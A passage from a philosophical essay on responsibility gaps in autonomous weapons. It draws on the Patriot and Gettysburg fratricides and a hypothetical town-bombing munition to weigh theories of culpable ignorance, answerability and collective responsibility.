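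Patriot's limits were also more widely known than in their example. Army testers knew about them, as did the manufacturer, Raytheon. The Defense Science Board had seen the encrypted identification system perform poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to *Machine Failing*, operators knew about most of these identification problems, and pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot because its radars locked on to them so often. Hawley, by contrast, writes that the army let users believe the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Both accounts may be right, because an operator can know that friendly aircraft often fail to identify themselves without knowing that the computer may then label one a missile.

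White's death fits this explanation less well. By then commanders had learned from the Tornado that Patriot made such mistakes, and had tried to guard against them. The tactical director either did not know or forgot what his order would do while the batteries were in automatic mode. He would not have learned this from a report giving Patriot's exact error rate. To control a weapon, people therefore also need to know which mode it is in and what a particular order will do. The ghost track may also have been a fault that developers had little chance of discovering beforehand.

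The British inquiry describes a crew choosing to fire at the Tornado, whereas the launcher that fired at White's aircraft did so automatically. White's death is therefore the clearer case of an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target, but the Tornado's loss better illustrates how knowledge fails to reach the person who needs it.

### Software updates

Patriot changed gradually over 25 years. Hawley writes that each addition moved operators a little further from controlling the weapon towards supervising a computer, while training stayed much the same. After 2003 the army developed new software, PDB-6, to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. In 2006 tests, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. The army's own evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the training standard provided, but Hawley's team came under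 enormous pressure to approve its release. The formal request mostly did not address the problems with training and human performance.

The army did make useful changes. It added a setting, Weapon Safe, that requires operators to consent to each engagement, and it taught crews to question the system's classifications. But as Armed Forces Journal explains, crews then needed still more training because changes to the equipment altered how they used it. Hawley reported in 2017 that the army had not substantially lengthened its courses and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

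An update can also make correct knowledge out of date. Suppose the commander in the truck example learns the town figure, and the developers then retrain the munition's classifier. In a repeat of the original test, the new version is right about 980 of the 1,000 vehicles it flags in the desert but only 70 of the 100 it flags in towns. The total is 1,050 out of 1,100, the same as before. A summary that gives only the overall figure would show no change, so the commander would still expect ten mistakes among 50 vehicles flagged in a town when he should expect fifteen.

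### What machine learning adds

After the Tornado's loss, investigators could identify a flaw in Patriot's rules, and a programmer could in principle narrow them. Small Wars Journal argues that a similar error in an AI system can be hidden in its training data and weights. Developers may know from tests that the munition performs badly in towns without knowing why, so they cannot say whether it will do as badly in the next town, where the trucks, dust and camouflage are different. The commander needs to know both the 80% figure and where it came from, and its origin is even easier to lose than the figure.

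Sometimes the developers have not found the limit either. If they tested the munition only in the desert, they have no figure for towns to pass on. A small trial in towns can also miss the problem, as can the commander's first few attacks there. Testing in realistic conditions is also difficult. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in real use.

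In that situation nobody understands the weapon, so the gap has a different cause from the one in the programmer–commander case. Better manuals would not close it, because their writers don't have the missing information. The army would have to test more or keep the munition out of towns. The developers do, however, know where they have not tested. If they tell the commander "we have no results for towns", he still cannot estimate the harm, but he knows this and has a reason to choose another weapon. People would have to pass that warning on through the same five handovers as a number, and they may be more likely to leave out the fact that a result is missing than to leave out a bad result.

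### Faster fielding in 2025 and 2026

Pentagon officials are using fast-track contracts and a special acquisition route for software to try to cut the time from idea to deployment from years to months, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. This could help developers and users learn from each other. *Machine Failing* blames many accidents on the traditional sequence of writing requirements, building the system and testing it with users only at the end, when changes are expensive. It contrasts this with flight-planning software from Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit. The developers corrected that software as problems arose during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which moved more than 120,000 people. But an error in a flight schedule is usually easier to notice and reverse than an error in a weapon's choice of target, and crews have no time to train on a version that arrives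 the day they use it.

Another commentary in War on the Rocks warns that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely is obsolete with generative AI models, which do many tasks and change constantly. It calls for more spending on training to stop operators from trusting such systems too much. It also notes that the department missed its deadline for the first demonstrations under its strategy for adopting AI faster, and had not reported publicly on the projects' status. Shorter contracts alone do not give testers more time to learn how each version behaves in a town.

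Older systems still cause similar accidents. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another aircraft. Its strike group had entered the Red Sea seven days earlier and had just come under attack from drones and anti-ship missiles. The navy published its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic. The Gettysburg, like the Vincennes, carries Aegis. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Aegis with Patriot to show that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. The shootdown happened even though differences in training and procedure may well make such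 accidents rarer.

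## Whether someone is still to blame for not knowing

Even if nobody meets the tracing condition, several people may have acted wrongly before the attack. In the truck example, the commander never asked how the munition performs in towns. The developers had the figure but did not make sure he saw it. An official may have cut the course that would have taught it to him. If any of them was at fault, critics can trace the ten mistaken attacks back to that fault, as people do with the drunk driver, and there is no responsibility gap.

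### Ignorance that does not excuse

The American philosopher Holly Smith gave a standard example of culpable ignorance in 1983. A doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know about the danger, but he would have known had he read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith called an earlier failure like not reading the journal a "benighting act", because it leaves a person in the dark later. The doctor should have found out, so not knowing does not excuse him.

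Philosophers disagree about whether someone must have knowingly done wrong to be to blame for their ignorance. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) contrasts two positions. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier wrong that the person knew to be wrong. George Sher thinks that someone can be responsible without ever being aware of acting wrongly, provided the ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them the person they are. If the question of towns never occurs to the commander, Zimmerman would excuse him, but Sher might not if the reason is that he takes no interest in how his equipment works.

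Zimmerman's view excuses most people who neglect a duty, since they seldom think at the time that they are doing wrong. But Sher's view is harsh on an officer whose lack of curiosity was caused by the army. Training had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the system, and it seems odd to treat that trust as a character flaw.

### Three versions of the truck example

Suppose first that the commander ignored a warning in his briefing pack that one in five vehicles flagged in a town would be civilian. If he read this, believed it and launched anyway, there is no responsibility gap. If he skipped the pack, knowing he ought to read it, Zimmerman and Sher would both blame him. The case is harder if he read the warning but gave it little weight because he had just watched 20 faultless attacks in the desert. He never thought he was doing wrong, which is enough for Zimmerman to excuse him. Most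 people would probably still blame him, because he had read the figure and had the authority to hold the munition back.

Now suppose nobody warned the officer. His only possible fault is that he didn't ask how accurate the system was in towns, and whether he should have asked depends on what he had read. If the manual gave the accuracy as "97% in desert trials", he had a duty to ask before attacking a town, because the figure obviously might not hold there. If it said only "97%", he had almost no reason to ask.

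The developers are easier to blame in this version because they knew the figure. The contract did not mention towns and the army did not share its plans, but armies fight in towns often enough that this is a weak excuse for silence. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon are responsible for the bad results if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. In his view, designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. One of his examples is a weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one.

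Blame becomes much harder to place if the developers did speak up, but only to the army's test centre, as the rules required. The official who shortened the course believed the manual covered towns, while the manual's writers believed the course did. Each assumption was reasonable, and nobody was in a position to see that both were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need this kind of case.

In the remaining version, the commander received a warning that only an engineer could understand. According to the manual, precision falls from 0.97 to 0.80 as the share of military vehicles in the scene falls from 0.52 to 0.12. This is accurate, and an engineer would recognise that it applies to most towns. An officer who realises that he does not understand the warning is careless if he launches without asking about it. But an officer may take 0.80 for a respectable score and not realise that he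 has missed anything.

The developers are at fault if they knew that officers would have to rely on the sentence. Van den Hoven's duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty surely extends to warnings. Yet the developers could sincerely believe that they had disclosed the limit, and the commander could sincerely believe that he had read the documents, so both would be surprised to be blamed.

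These versions partly meet the challenge in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) to specify when such gaps occur. Königs argues that once people who believe in these gaps accept a plausible limit on them, it is no longer clear which situations are left. For example, someone who uses a weapon maliciously or carelessly creates no gap, because that person is responsible. In the truck example, a gap remains only if the developers reported the figure as they should have, the people between them and the commander had good reason to think that he had it, and the commander had no particular reason to ask.

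*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept defective and proposing to replace it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Such a distinction would suit the truck example, where the commander has the authority to decide whether to launch and lacks only knowledge.

### Control over the risk

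In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raised another objection, which does not depend on finding anyone at fault. He argued that a commander controls what matters when he decides whether to deploy the weapon, even though he doesn't choose the targets. Himmelreich defines a commander as controlling an outcome if he can give an order and the outcome would occur if he gave it but not if he didn't. This must hold in all relevantly similar situations.

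By this definition, the commander in the truck example does not control the destruction of any particular truck. If he gave the same order on a similar morning, the munitions might hit different vehicles. Himmelreich distinguishes this particular outcome from a "probabilistic" one, in which some target or other is bombed, or none is. The commander does control the probabilistic outcome, because nothing would be bombed without his order. Himmelreich compares him with a killer whose machine kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

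Unlike the killer, the commander has no bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue. A rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the risk, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader wanted both to survive and may have done nothing wrong, but others can still ask him to justify the decision. Himmelreich holds the commander responsible in this milder sense, and accepts that the commander is responsible only for taking the risk, not for the particular bombing.

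This argument works well against Matthias and Sparrow, who doubted that the commander had enough control, but less well in the programmer–commander case, where the problem is a lack of knowledge. Himmelreich considers whether ignorance might bring the gap back and thinks it unlikely. He argues that anyone can foresee that a weapon will make some mistakes, and that armies will test their weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is. In the truck example, the army tested the weapon but nobody told the commander the results.

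It matters which risk he thought he was taking. At the 3% error rate he assumed, the chance of ten or more mistakes among 50 flagged vehicles is about one in 500,000. At the true rate of 20%, it is about 56%. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a result can be and still be part of the risk a commander answers for. If any result counts, however unlikely it seemed, then an officer who foresees that "mistakes might happen" is responsible for almost anything. If only the risk he could reasonably have estimated counts, we still have to ask whether he should have known about towns.

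Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, bases a similar argument on how machines start operating. He imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots improvise a substitute and build a car that differs from the design. Calderonio concedes that attributing the whole result to the person who pressed the button may go too far, because that person could neither foresee nor control it. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because they only carried out a program that someone else had started. People are different, in his view, because a man woken by an alarm clock can still stay in bed.

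Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's commander, who could have left the weapon switched off and could foresee that it might make errors. Pressing the button was the last relevant human decision, so others can blame him for what followed. In another passage, Calderonio claims only that his reasoning may narrow the responsibility gap without entirely closing it.

The more modest claim is better supported. The commander helped cause the deaths, since they would not have happened without his order, but the same is true of the nurse with the wrongly filled ampoule, and people excuse her. Focusing on the button also draws attention away from earlier decisions. The attacks depended too on the developers' choice to deliver the munition without making sure that anyone understood the town figure.

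### Blame for carelessness and blame for deaths

Suppose the commander saw the words "desert trials" and carelessly never asked about towns. He is to blame for not asking, but it does not follow that he is to blame for what happened to the people in the trucks.

A second commander might make the same mistake on the same day, but in a town that all the civilians have left. His munitions would destroy only military vehicles, though he would be just as careless as the first commander. Philosophers who think luck cannot affect how much blame a person deserves would blame the two equally, so on their view the deaths add nothing to the first commander's blame. Others accept what they call resultant moral luck and think the first commander is to blame for the deaths as well.

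Under the first answer, the blame still seems too small for the harm, because failing to ask a question is an ordinary lapse and the wrongful destruction of ten vehicles is a catastrophe for the families concerned. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines such a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions call for. By this definition, a gap can exist even if the commander, a developer and the official are all somewhat to blame. In 2016, John Danaher described a related "retribution gap", which arises when people strongly want to punish someone for a harm done by a machine but can find nobody who deserves it.

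The truck example shows the rough size of the mismatch. The commander knowingly accepted 1.5 expected mistakes, a choice he may or may not be able to defend. The developers could have predicted the other 8.5, but he did not know he was risking them.

It's doubtful, however, that the amount of blame should match the size of the harm. A driver who glances at her phone usually harms no one. When someone does die, people struggle to say whether she deserves more blame than drivers who did the same and harmed no one, but they don't usually conclude that some responsibility is missing. The mismatch in the truck example may be the same puzzle on a larger scale.

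An army differs from distracted drivers in a way that seems important, because it decides how to divide work among developers, trainers and commanders, whereas nobody arranges for drivers to be distracted. If the army divides the work so finely that each person's lapse is small, it can expect large harms for which nobody deserves much blame. Whether the army itself could then bear the remaining blame depends on whether organisations can be responsible at all.

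### Whether a person must feel responsible

The programmers in the 2018 case might be responsible for the weapon's use even though they do not feel responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory makes this hard to claim, because it requires people to have taken responsibility. They think people normally do this while growing up, and do it for a kind of mechanism rather than for each act. Someone who took responsibility long ago for what she does after deliberating need not take it again each time she deliberates.

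The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that this requirement makes responsibility depend too much on what people believe about themselves. Someone who becomes convinced that nobody is ever morally responsible does not see himself as a fair target for blame, yet he still seems blameworthy if he cheats a friend. Neal Judisch questioned whether the requirement achieves its purpose. Fischer and Ravizza use it partly to explain why people are not responsible for what others manipulate them into doing, but a sufficiently skilled manipulator might implant the required beliefs too. Fischer and Ravizza also require the beliefs to rest on appropriate evidence, which rules out some of these cases but doesn't help much with Mele's sceptic, who may have thought hard about the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion.

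The objection is more serious for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who treat the weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. A programmer may have learned as a child to answer for her own decisions, but she would have to take responsibility for a mechanism that includes a munition as an adult, in an office where everyone may assume that the customer will do so. If she never does, the theory seems to excuse her, even though she knows how many civilian trucks the munition will hit.

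Their best reply is that tracing is also meant to prevent harm. The town is safer only if one of the programmers expects to be asked about those trucks and calls the army.

Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, also treats prevention as more pressing than blame. Khomkhunsorn denies that AI creates any gap in culpability. Nobody is to blame for harm that came from an accident beyond anyone's control and involved no intent, negligence or recklessness. In other cases, someone who designed, supervised or commanded the system has failed, and their indirect control over it is enough to make them culpable. Khomkhunsorn worries more that people who rely on automation stop experiencing its results as their own, and so stop explaining them or trying to prevent them.

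But like Himmelreich, Khomkhunsorn largely sets knowledge aside, arguing that anyone who deploys an autonomous weapon should foresee the risk to life. The commander did foresee a risk, but he badly underestimated it. An argument about prevention cannot show that nobody is to blame, and the three versions of the truck example suggest that somebody often will be to blame.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

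Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the responsibility gap by voluntarily accepting responsibility beforehand for everything an autonomous weapon does. They called this "blank check" responsibility because the person needs no causal connection to the weapon's actions beyond the agreement. In return, the role would carry social prestige.

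The proposal would give victims a named person to hold responsible, and an officer who had signed would have a strong motive to ask questions before a launch. It is less clear that a signature can make anyone deserve punishment, since an innocent man who signs a confession does not become guilty. Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher in Hamburg, rejected the proposal in an earlier article because it involved accepting liability to blame and punishment. He argued instead that suitably placed people can declare, before or after a weapon causes harm, that they will answer for it by owing others an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he acknowledges that the strongest objection to any such view is that saying "I hereby make myself responsible" cannot create responsibility from nothing.

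If the commander in the 2018 case made the declaration, it would achieve no more than an order naming him as responsible. It could even do harm if the developers took his signature as proof that they need not think about the matter further. A declaration from a senior developer would be more useful because she has the figure, and she would have a reason to make sure the commander received it if she might have to explain ten burnt-out trucks to an inquiry.

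### Owing an answer without being at fault

Two other proposals begin with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but people would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on. Williams wrote that the driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not.

Goetze explains this reaction through the concept of moral entanglement. People are entangled with an event when it is unclear where their own agency ends and something else's begins. Parents are entangled with their children in this way. If a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents should apologise and help clean up, although they did not pour it. Someone who is entangled has reasons to take on some of the duties of a person at fault.

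Developers have this relation to the systems they build because they determine how a machine will respond to the situations it encounters. Goetze argues that this remains true of machine learning, because people choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training is complete. After the attack on the town, the developers of the munition should therefore apologise, explain what caused the classifier's mistakes and help put things right, even if none of them is to blame.

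This fits the discomfort many people would feel if the developers said the attack had nothing to do with them. But Goetze treats an entanglement as stronger when the connection is more important to the person's identity, which is why parents have more to answer for than citizens whose state does wrong. An engineer who regards herself as a maker of general-purpose components, as many of Widder and Nafus's interviewees did, may have a very weak connection with the munition. This is a difficulty because the engineers who identify least with the weapon then have the weakest reasons to take responsibility for it, and their attitude caused concern in the first place.

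Kiener avoids this by leaving identity out. He holds that a person owes an answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this "strict moral answerability" because it doesn't require fault. Answerability in the tracing condition depends on what people are aware of, but on Kiener's view a developer can owe the families an answer without being aware that she does.

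Kiener supports this with an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone has a reason to do something and doesn't do it, they still have a reason to do the next best thing. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution but still hit a child. According to Kiener, the next best thing is for him to acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure the family that he was not indifferent to their child, and refusing to do so would be a further wrong.

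With AI, the causes are usually spread among several people. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Both Carol and Dan owe an answer, and neither can avoid it by blaming the other, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it.

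The truck example has the same structure. The developers built a classifier that errs in towns, the commander sent it over a town, and all of them had a duty to guard against attacks on civilians. On this view, too many people are responsible. Kiener calls this abundance and considers it a problem in its own right, because nobody can question everyone who contributed to a complex system, and it is arbitrary and unjust to pick a few. He now thinks declarations are useful here. Someone who steps forward was already responsible, but by doing so gives others permission to single that person out.

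The official who cut the training is a harder case. He had a duty, but he contributed by failing to provide the training, and Kiener sets aside the difficulties that omissions raise for theories of responsibility. Kiener does note that anyone who drops the causal requirement will count even more people as responsible.

A critic can accept all this and still object that blame was missing. Kiener answers that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. If armies and companies had a fair system for demanding answers, he thinks it unclear why anyone would also need blame, except when the answers reveal a fault. This is plausible for the lorry driver but less convincing for an army, where people who can always satisfy an inquiry with an honest explanation may have little reason to change how they work. His view would at least make the developers answer to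 the inquiry, which the investigations of the Patriot shootdowns apparently did not do.

### Gaps that may be tolerable

Some philosophers think a responsibility gap need not be a reason to give up autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller's deflationist test is whether a machine keeps risks low and distributes them fairly. They argued in 2016 that some autonomous weapons could pass this test if governments regulated how companies design and make them.

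Using the munition over the town would do badly on this test, because it puts an extra risk on the people who live there that the army could have reduced with one clear sentence in a briefing. The deflationist view does not excuse an army that had the figure and failed to pass it on.

John Danaher, who had earlier warned of the retribution gap, argued in 2022 that people should sometimes welcome such gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important and no answer is clearly right. Making them is a heavy burden, and Danaher thinks people can sometimes reasonably hand them to a machine. A commander who has to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives may face such a choice. But the commander in the truck example doesn't know how much is at stake on one side. Since he doesn't know that he has made a tragic choice, he isn't escaping one.

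Königs also asks why anyone should worry about responsibility gaps if they occur. He considers two reasons, that the gaps would have bad consequences and that they would violate the moral rules for fighting a war, and finds neither convincing. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this position is incoherent, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that something is missing that ought to be there. A gap that concerns nobody therefore makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

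Champagne is probably right about the word, but his point does not settle how much a particular gap should trouble an army, since a gap can be regrettable and still worth accepting. Suppose the developers tested the munition in several towns and reported 80%, and the commander asked for the figure and judged the attack justified. Dust from a nearby quarry then doubled the error rate, an effect no test had revealed. Nobody was careless about the additional deaths, and it is hard to see who is to blame for them. The commander and the developers would still owe the families an explanation and have a duty to test the munition in dust before anyone used it again.

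## Whether an organisation can be responsible when no single member is

An army can divide its work so finely that the destruction of ten civilian trucks results only from small lapses by many people. In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible".

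In such a case, some people may still be responsible, even if nobody can identify them. The philosopher Philip Pettit made a stronger claim, that an organisation can be responsible for something when none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss this as the "problem of no hands" and think that both Thompson and Pettit reached their conclusions too quickly.

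If Pettit is right, a defence ministry might fill the gap in the truck example by understanding the weapon and answering for it, even though no single member does both. The tracing condition requires a person, but someone who mainly wants a fair target for blame might accept an institution.

### What a ministry knows

It is easier to show that a ministry answers for its weapons than that it understands them. It employs lawyers and press officers because it expects parliament, courts and families to hold it to account for what the weapons do.

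Under the most generous test, an organisation knows whatever any of its members knows. The ministry then knows the town figure as soon as one tester writes it down. But the ministry would also know anything a tester noticed and never mentioned, even though this could not have affected its decisions.

Many defenders of group agency are functionalists about the mind. They hold that anything has a belief if it has a state that functions as one, which includes guiding action. By that standard the ministry believes the desert figure, because it acts on that figure when it sends munitions over a town and plans for one or two mistakes. The town figure is in an annex and has no effect on the launch. Like its commander, the ministry therefore accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

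An organisation can also know something for one purpose and not for another. If the ministry's buyers had used the town figure to negotiate a lower price, the ministry would have known it for that purpose. The same can be true of people. If a doctor has read that a patient is allergic to penicillin and prescribes it anyway, we say she forgot, not that she never knew. This comparison counts against the ministry, because forgetting something so important is usually a fault.

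The ministry comes closer to meeting the tracing condition on the capacity reading, which requires only that it was in a position to understand. It had the test report and could have ordered the test centre to brief every commander who used the munition. The commander could not have given that order, because he did not know there was anything to be briefed about, and the testers had no authority over commanders.

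The philosopher Gunnar Björnsson gives an example of a group with a duty that no member has alone. Ten children are drowning, and each of three men on the shore can save one. They could save all ten with a raft, but it takes two men to push it into the water. The men together ought to save all ten, although each by himself ought to save one. Similarly, several departments must cooperate to get the town figure from the test report to the launch, and only the ministry can make them do so.

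If the developers work for a contractor that never delivered the annex, the ministry did not have the figure at all. It is much less plausible to treat the ministry and the contractor together as a single agent, because they have a contract but no common procedure for making decisions, and each may want to keep things from the other. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a loose collection of strangers can be to blame for failing to organise, for example when passengers on a train watch an assault they could stop together. On her view, the ministry and the contractor might share the blame for failing to arrange for test results to be passed on.

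### Responsibility along the chain of command

Some writers think the ordinary military hierarchy already solves the problem. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013) describes the hierarchy as a system that distributes responsibility among decision-makers at different levels and limits the freedom of each. If an army uses autonomous weapons within this system, he argues, the weapons' creators and the civilian and military superiors are responsible for what the weapons do. Wood (2024) argues that in almost every case some person or group is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, holds that AI speeds up a long trend towards killing at a distance without fundamentally altering the moral structure that governs it.

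None of this requires an organisation to be an agent, since the responsibility falls on individuals at different levels. Dividing responsibility this way works well when the people at each level know what they need to know. In the truck example, the developers, the official who cut the course and the commander each bear a share, but the commander's share still rests on a decision he made with the wrong figure.

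In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman uses a crime that involved no machines to argue that responsibility extends up the chain of command. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, the American soldier Steven Green left his post with three others and murdered a family of four. The army had waived his criminal record to enlist him, and he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames Green, and separately blames the leaders who kept him on duty. He thinks those leaders might have been negligent even if Green had killed nobody, because commanders have to judge whether the people who kill under their orders can tell combatants from civilians. In his view, commanders have to make the same judgement about weapons, which have no moral understanding at all.

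He cites Captor as a precedent. It was an American sea mine of the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Naval commanders were responsible, whatever the mine's error rate, for choosing where and when to lay it so as to limit the danger to civilian ships. But a commander can only choose sensibly if he knows roughly how often the mine mistakes a tanker for a submarine. Green's battalion commander had heard the warning himself, unlike the commander in the truck example.

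Schieman would probably still blame the commander, because he holds that an officer answers for his competence as well as for his knowledge and intentions. He responds to the complaint that this is unfair with "so much the worse for fairness". That concedes a good deal to Sparrow, who argued that armies would have to choose between blaming someone unfairly and blaming no one.

Schieman also holds the political community partly responsible for how soldiers kill on its behalf, and he warns that "many of us" could come to share the blame for wrongful killing by machines. He does not work out how large a citizen's share would be. Most voters have never heard of the munition and could not obtain the test report, so it is hard to see what they did wrong. It is more plausible that they owe the families compensation, which they pay through taxes, and an inquiry, which they can demand from their representatives.

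Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots*, applies the idea of group agency to the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces and arms companies, which lacks the common decision procedure that a ministry has. Pettit and Christian List have suggested that people can hold a group responsible before it is fully fit to be held responsible, much as parents do with children. Taylor would allow this only if it pushes the group to develop the agency it lacks. In the truck example, a parliament might fine the ministry and the contractor jointly to get them to set up a shared office for test results. The fine would be justified by its effect, not by whether the two deserved it.

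### Letting individuals off

If the ministry takes the blame for the trucks, the people inside it may escape blame themselves. A ministry cannot go to prison, and any compensation it pays comes from taxpayers. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, raise this worry about the gas leak at Bhopal, the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise and the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In such cases, concluding that no individual was responsible would excuse culpable managers.

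Defenders of group responsibility reply that blaming an organisation does not exclude blaming its members. Schieman blames Green's superiors without blaming Green any less. A ministry can owe the families compensation and a better training course while the official who cut the old course answers for that decision. Not everyone who works for the ministry has to share its blame. Soldiers who neither took part in a decision nor knew about it can reasonably be left out, as can a committee member who resigned over it and opposed it from outside. Taxpayers do bear some of the cost, but innocent people also suffer when a court imprisons a parent, and few people conclude that courts should stop doing so.

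This answers the objection in principle, but institutions do not always use both kinds of blame. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, nobody faced discipline, and the army changed the software but left its courses largely unchanged. An army can therefore accept that its arrangements failed and still leave an important part of them in place, though we cannot tell from one case whether naming a responsible trainer would have led it to change the courses.

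### An attack that nobody wanted

Pettit thinks a group can be responsible when none of its members is, mainly because of a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a panel of three has to decide whether to use the munition over a town. Under its rules, the attack goes ahead if a majority answers "yes" to each of three questions.

| | Is the munition accurate enough in towns? | Are the targets important enough? | Is there no safer weapon? | Member's own view of the attack |
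|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| **Intelligence officer** | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| **Planner** | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| **Panel** | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | 3 to 0 against |

The panel approves the attack although every member opposes it. The same result is possible with ten members and ten questions, even if each question passes by nine votes to one. Pettit concludes that no member is responsible for the decision, because each of them thought it wrong and answered every question honestly.

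Braham and van Hees disagree, because any member could have stopped the attack. If the engineer had also voted "no" on the importance of the targets, the group would have answered "no" by two votes to one. They consider such strategic voting a reasonable option, so a member who does not use it can be responsible for the result. Only someone who thinks insincere voting is wrong will find nobody responsible, an outcome Braham and van Hees call a "normative void".

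A weapons panel has good reason to want honest answers from its experts, which is a point in Pettit's favour, though it could also hold a final vote on the attack. The panel fails differently from the people in the truck example, because the engineer knows that the munition performs badly in towns and tells the people who decide, but the voting rule discards her answer.

Braham and van Hees also describe an "epistemic void", which is closer to the programmer–commander case. In it, each person has a false but justified belief and assigns zero probability to what actually happens. The commander in the truck example, however, expects 1.5 mistaken attacks and knows he could reduce this to zero by keeping the munitions on the ground. On their account he is responsible, because he had a way to avoid contributing to the harm and did not take it. They have no separate category for someone who foresaw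 a risk but underestimated it nearly sevenfold.

### Voids, fragmentation and dictators

Braham and van Hees proved a more general result about group decisions. They count a person as responsible for a feature of an outcome if the person meets three requirements. The person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. The person's action must have been a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the feature. The person must also have had another option that was less likely to contribute to the feature.

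A responsibility void is an outcome with a feature for which nobody is responsible. Fragmentation occurs when the responsible people are responsible for different features. Braham and van Hees illustrate fragmentation with a committee that hires a lecturer, but a military committee can have the same structure. Suppose the chair votes to use the munition, a second officer votes for artillery and a third votes to call off the attack. The chair breaks the tie in favour of the munition. The second officer helped to bring about an attack and could have voted against having one, so she is responsible for the attack taking place, but not for the army's failure to use artillery. The third officer is responsible for the army's failure to use artillery, but not for the attack taking place.

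According to the theorem, a procedure that can never produce a void or fragmentation has a dictator, someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. Armies cannot usually work like that. The commander in the truck example cannot launch a munition the developers have not delivered. An army that wants to rule out voids must therefore accept fragmentation, which Braham and van Hees recommend. This seems acceptable in the truck example, where most people would want the developers to answer for their silence and the commander for the launch. But Braham and van Hees warn that fragmentation makes it harder to compare people's shares, and that those who want to avoid blame can exploit this.

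The theorem applies only if there are at least three possible outcomes, so it does not cover a case where the only outcomes are "civilian trucks hit" and "no civilian trucks hit". It also assumes that almost any set of outcomes may count as a morally relevant feature, that only individuals can bear responsibility, and that every alternative open to them is reasonable. Even under these assumptions, it guarantees only that some course of events under the procedure leads to a void or to fragmentation. That course of events may never occur.

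Most importantly, Braham and van Hees assume that everyone has the relevant knowledge about the decision, which excludes the programmer–commander case. Their theorem also does not imply that the tracing condition requires a dictator, because a person can understand a weapon and expect to answer for it without being able to force every outcome.

### The truck example as two decisions

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study decisions that people make one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. They count someone as responsible for a harm if that person could have taken an action that was certain to prevent it, whatever anyone else did. A gap occurs if the harm happens and nobody meets this test. If more than one person meets it, responsibility is diffuse, which Jiang and Naumov also consider undesirable because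 people may blame one another or wait for someone else to act.

In the truck example, the developers first decide whether to release the munition for use in towns, and the commander then decides whether to launch it.

| | Commander launches | Commander holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers release** | Civilian trucks hit | No civilian trucks hit |
| **Developers withhold** | No civilian trucks hit | No civilian trucks hit |

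Let r mean that the developers release the munition and l that the commander launches it. The harm occurs if r ∧ l. The developers could have prevented it whatever the commander did, because

∃r ∀l ¬(r ∧ l).

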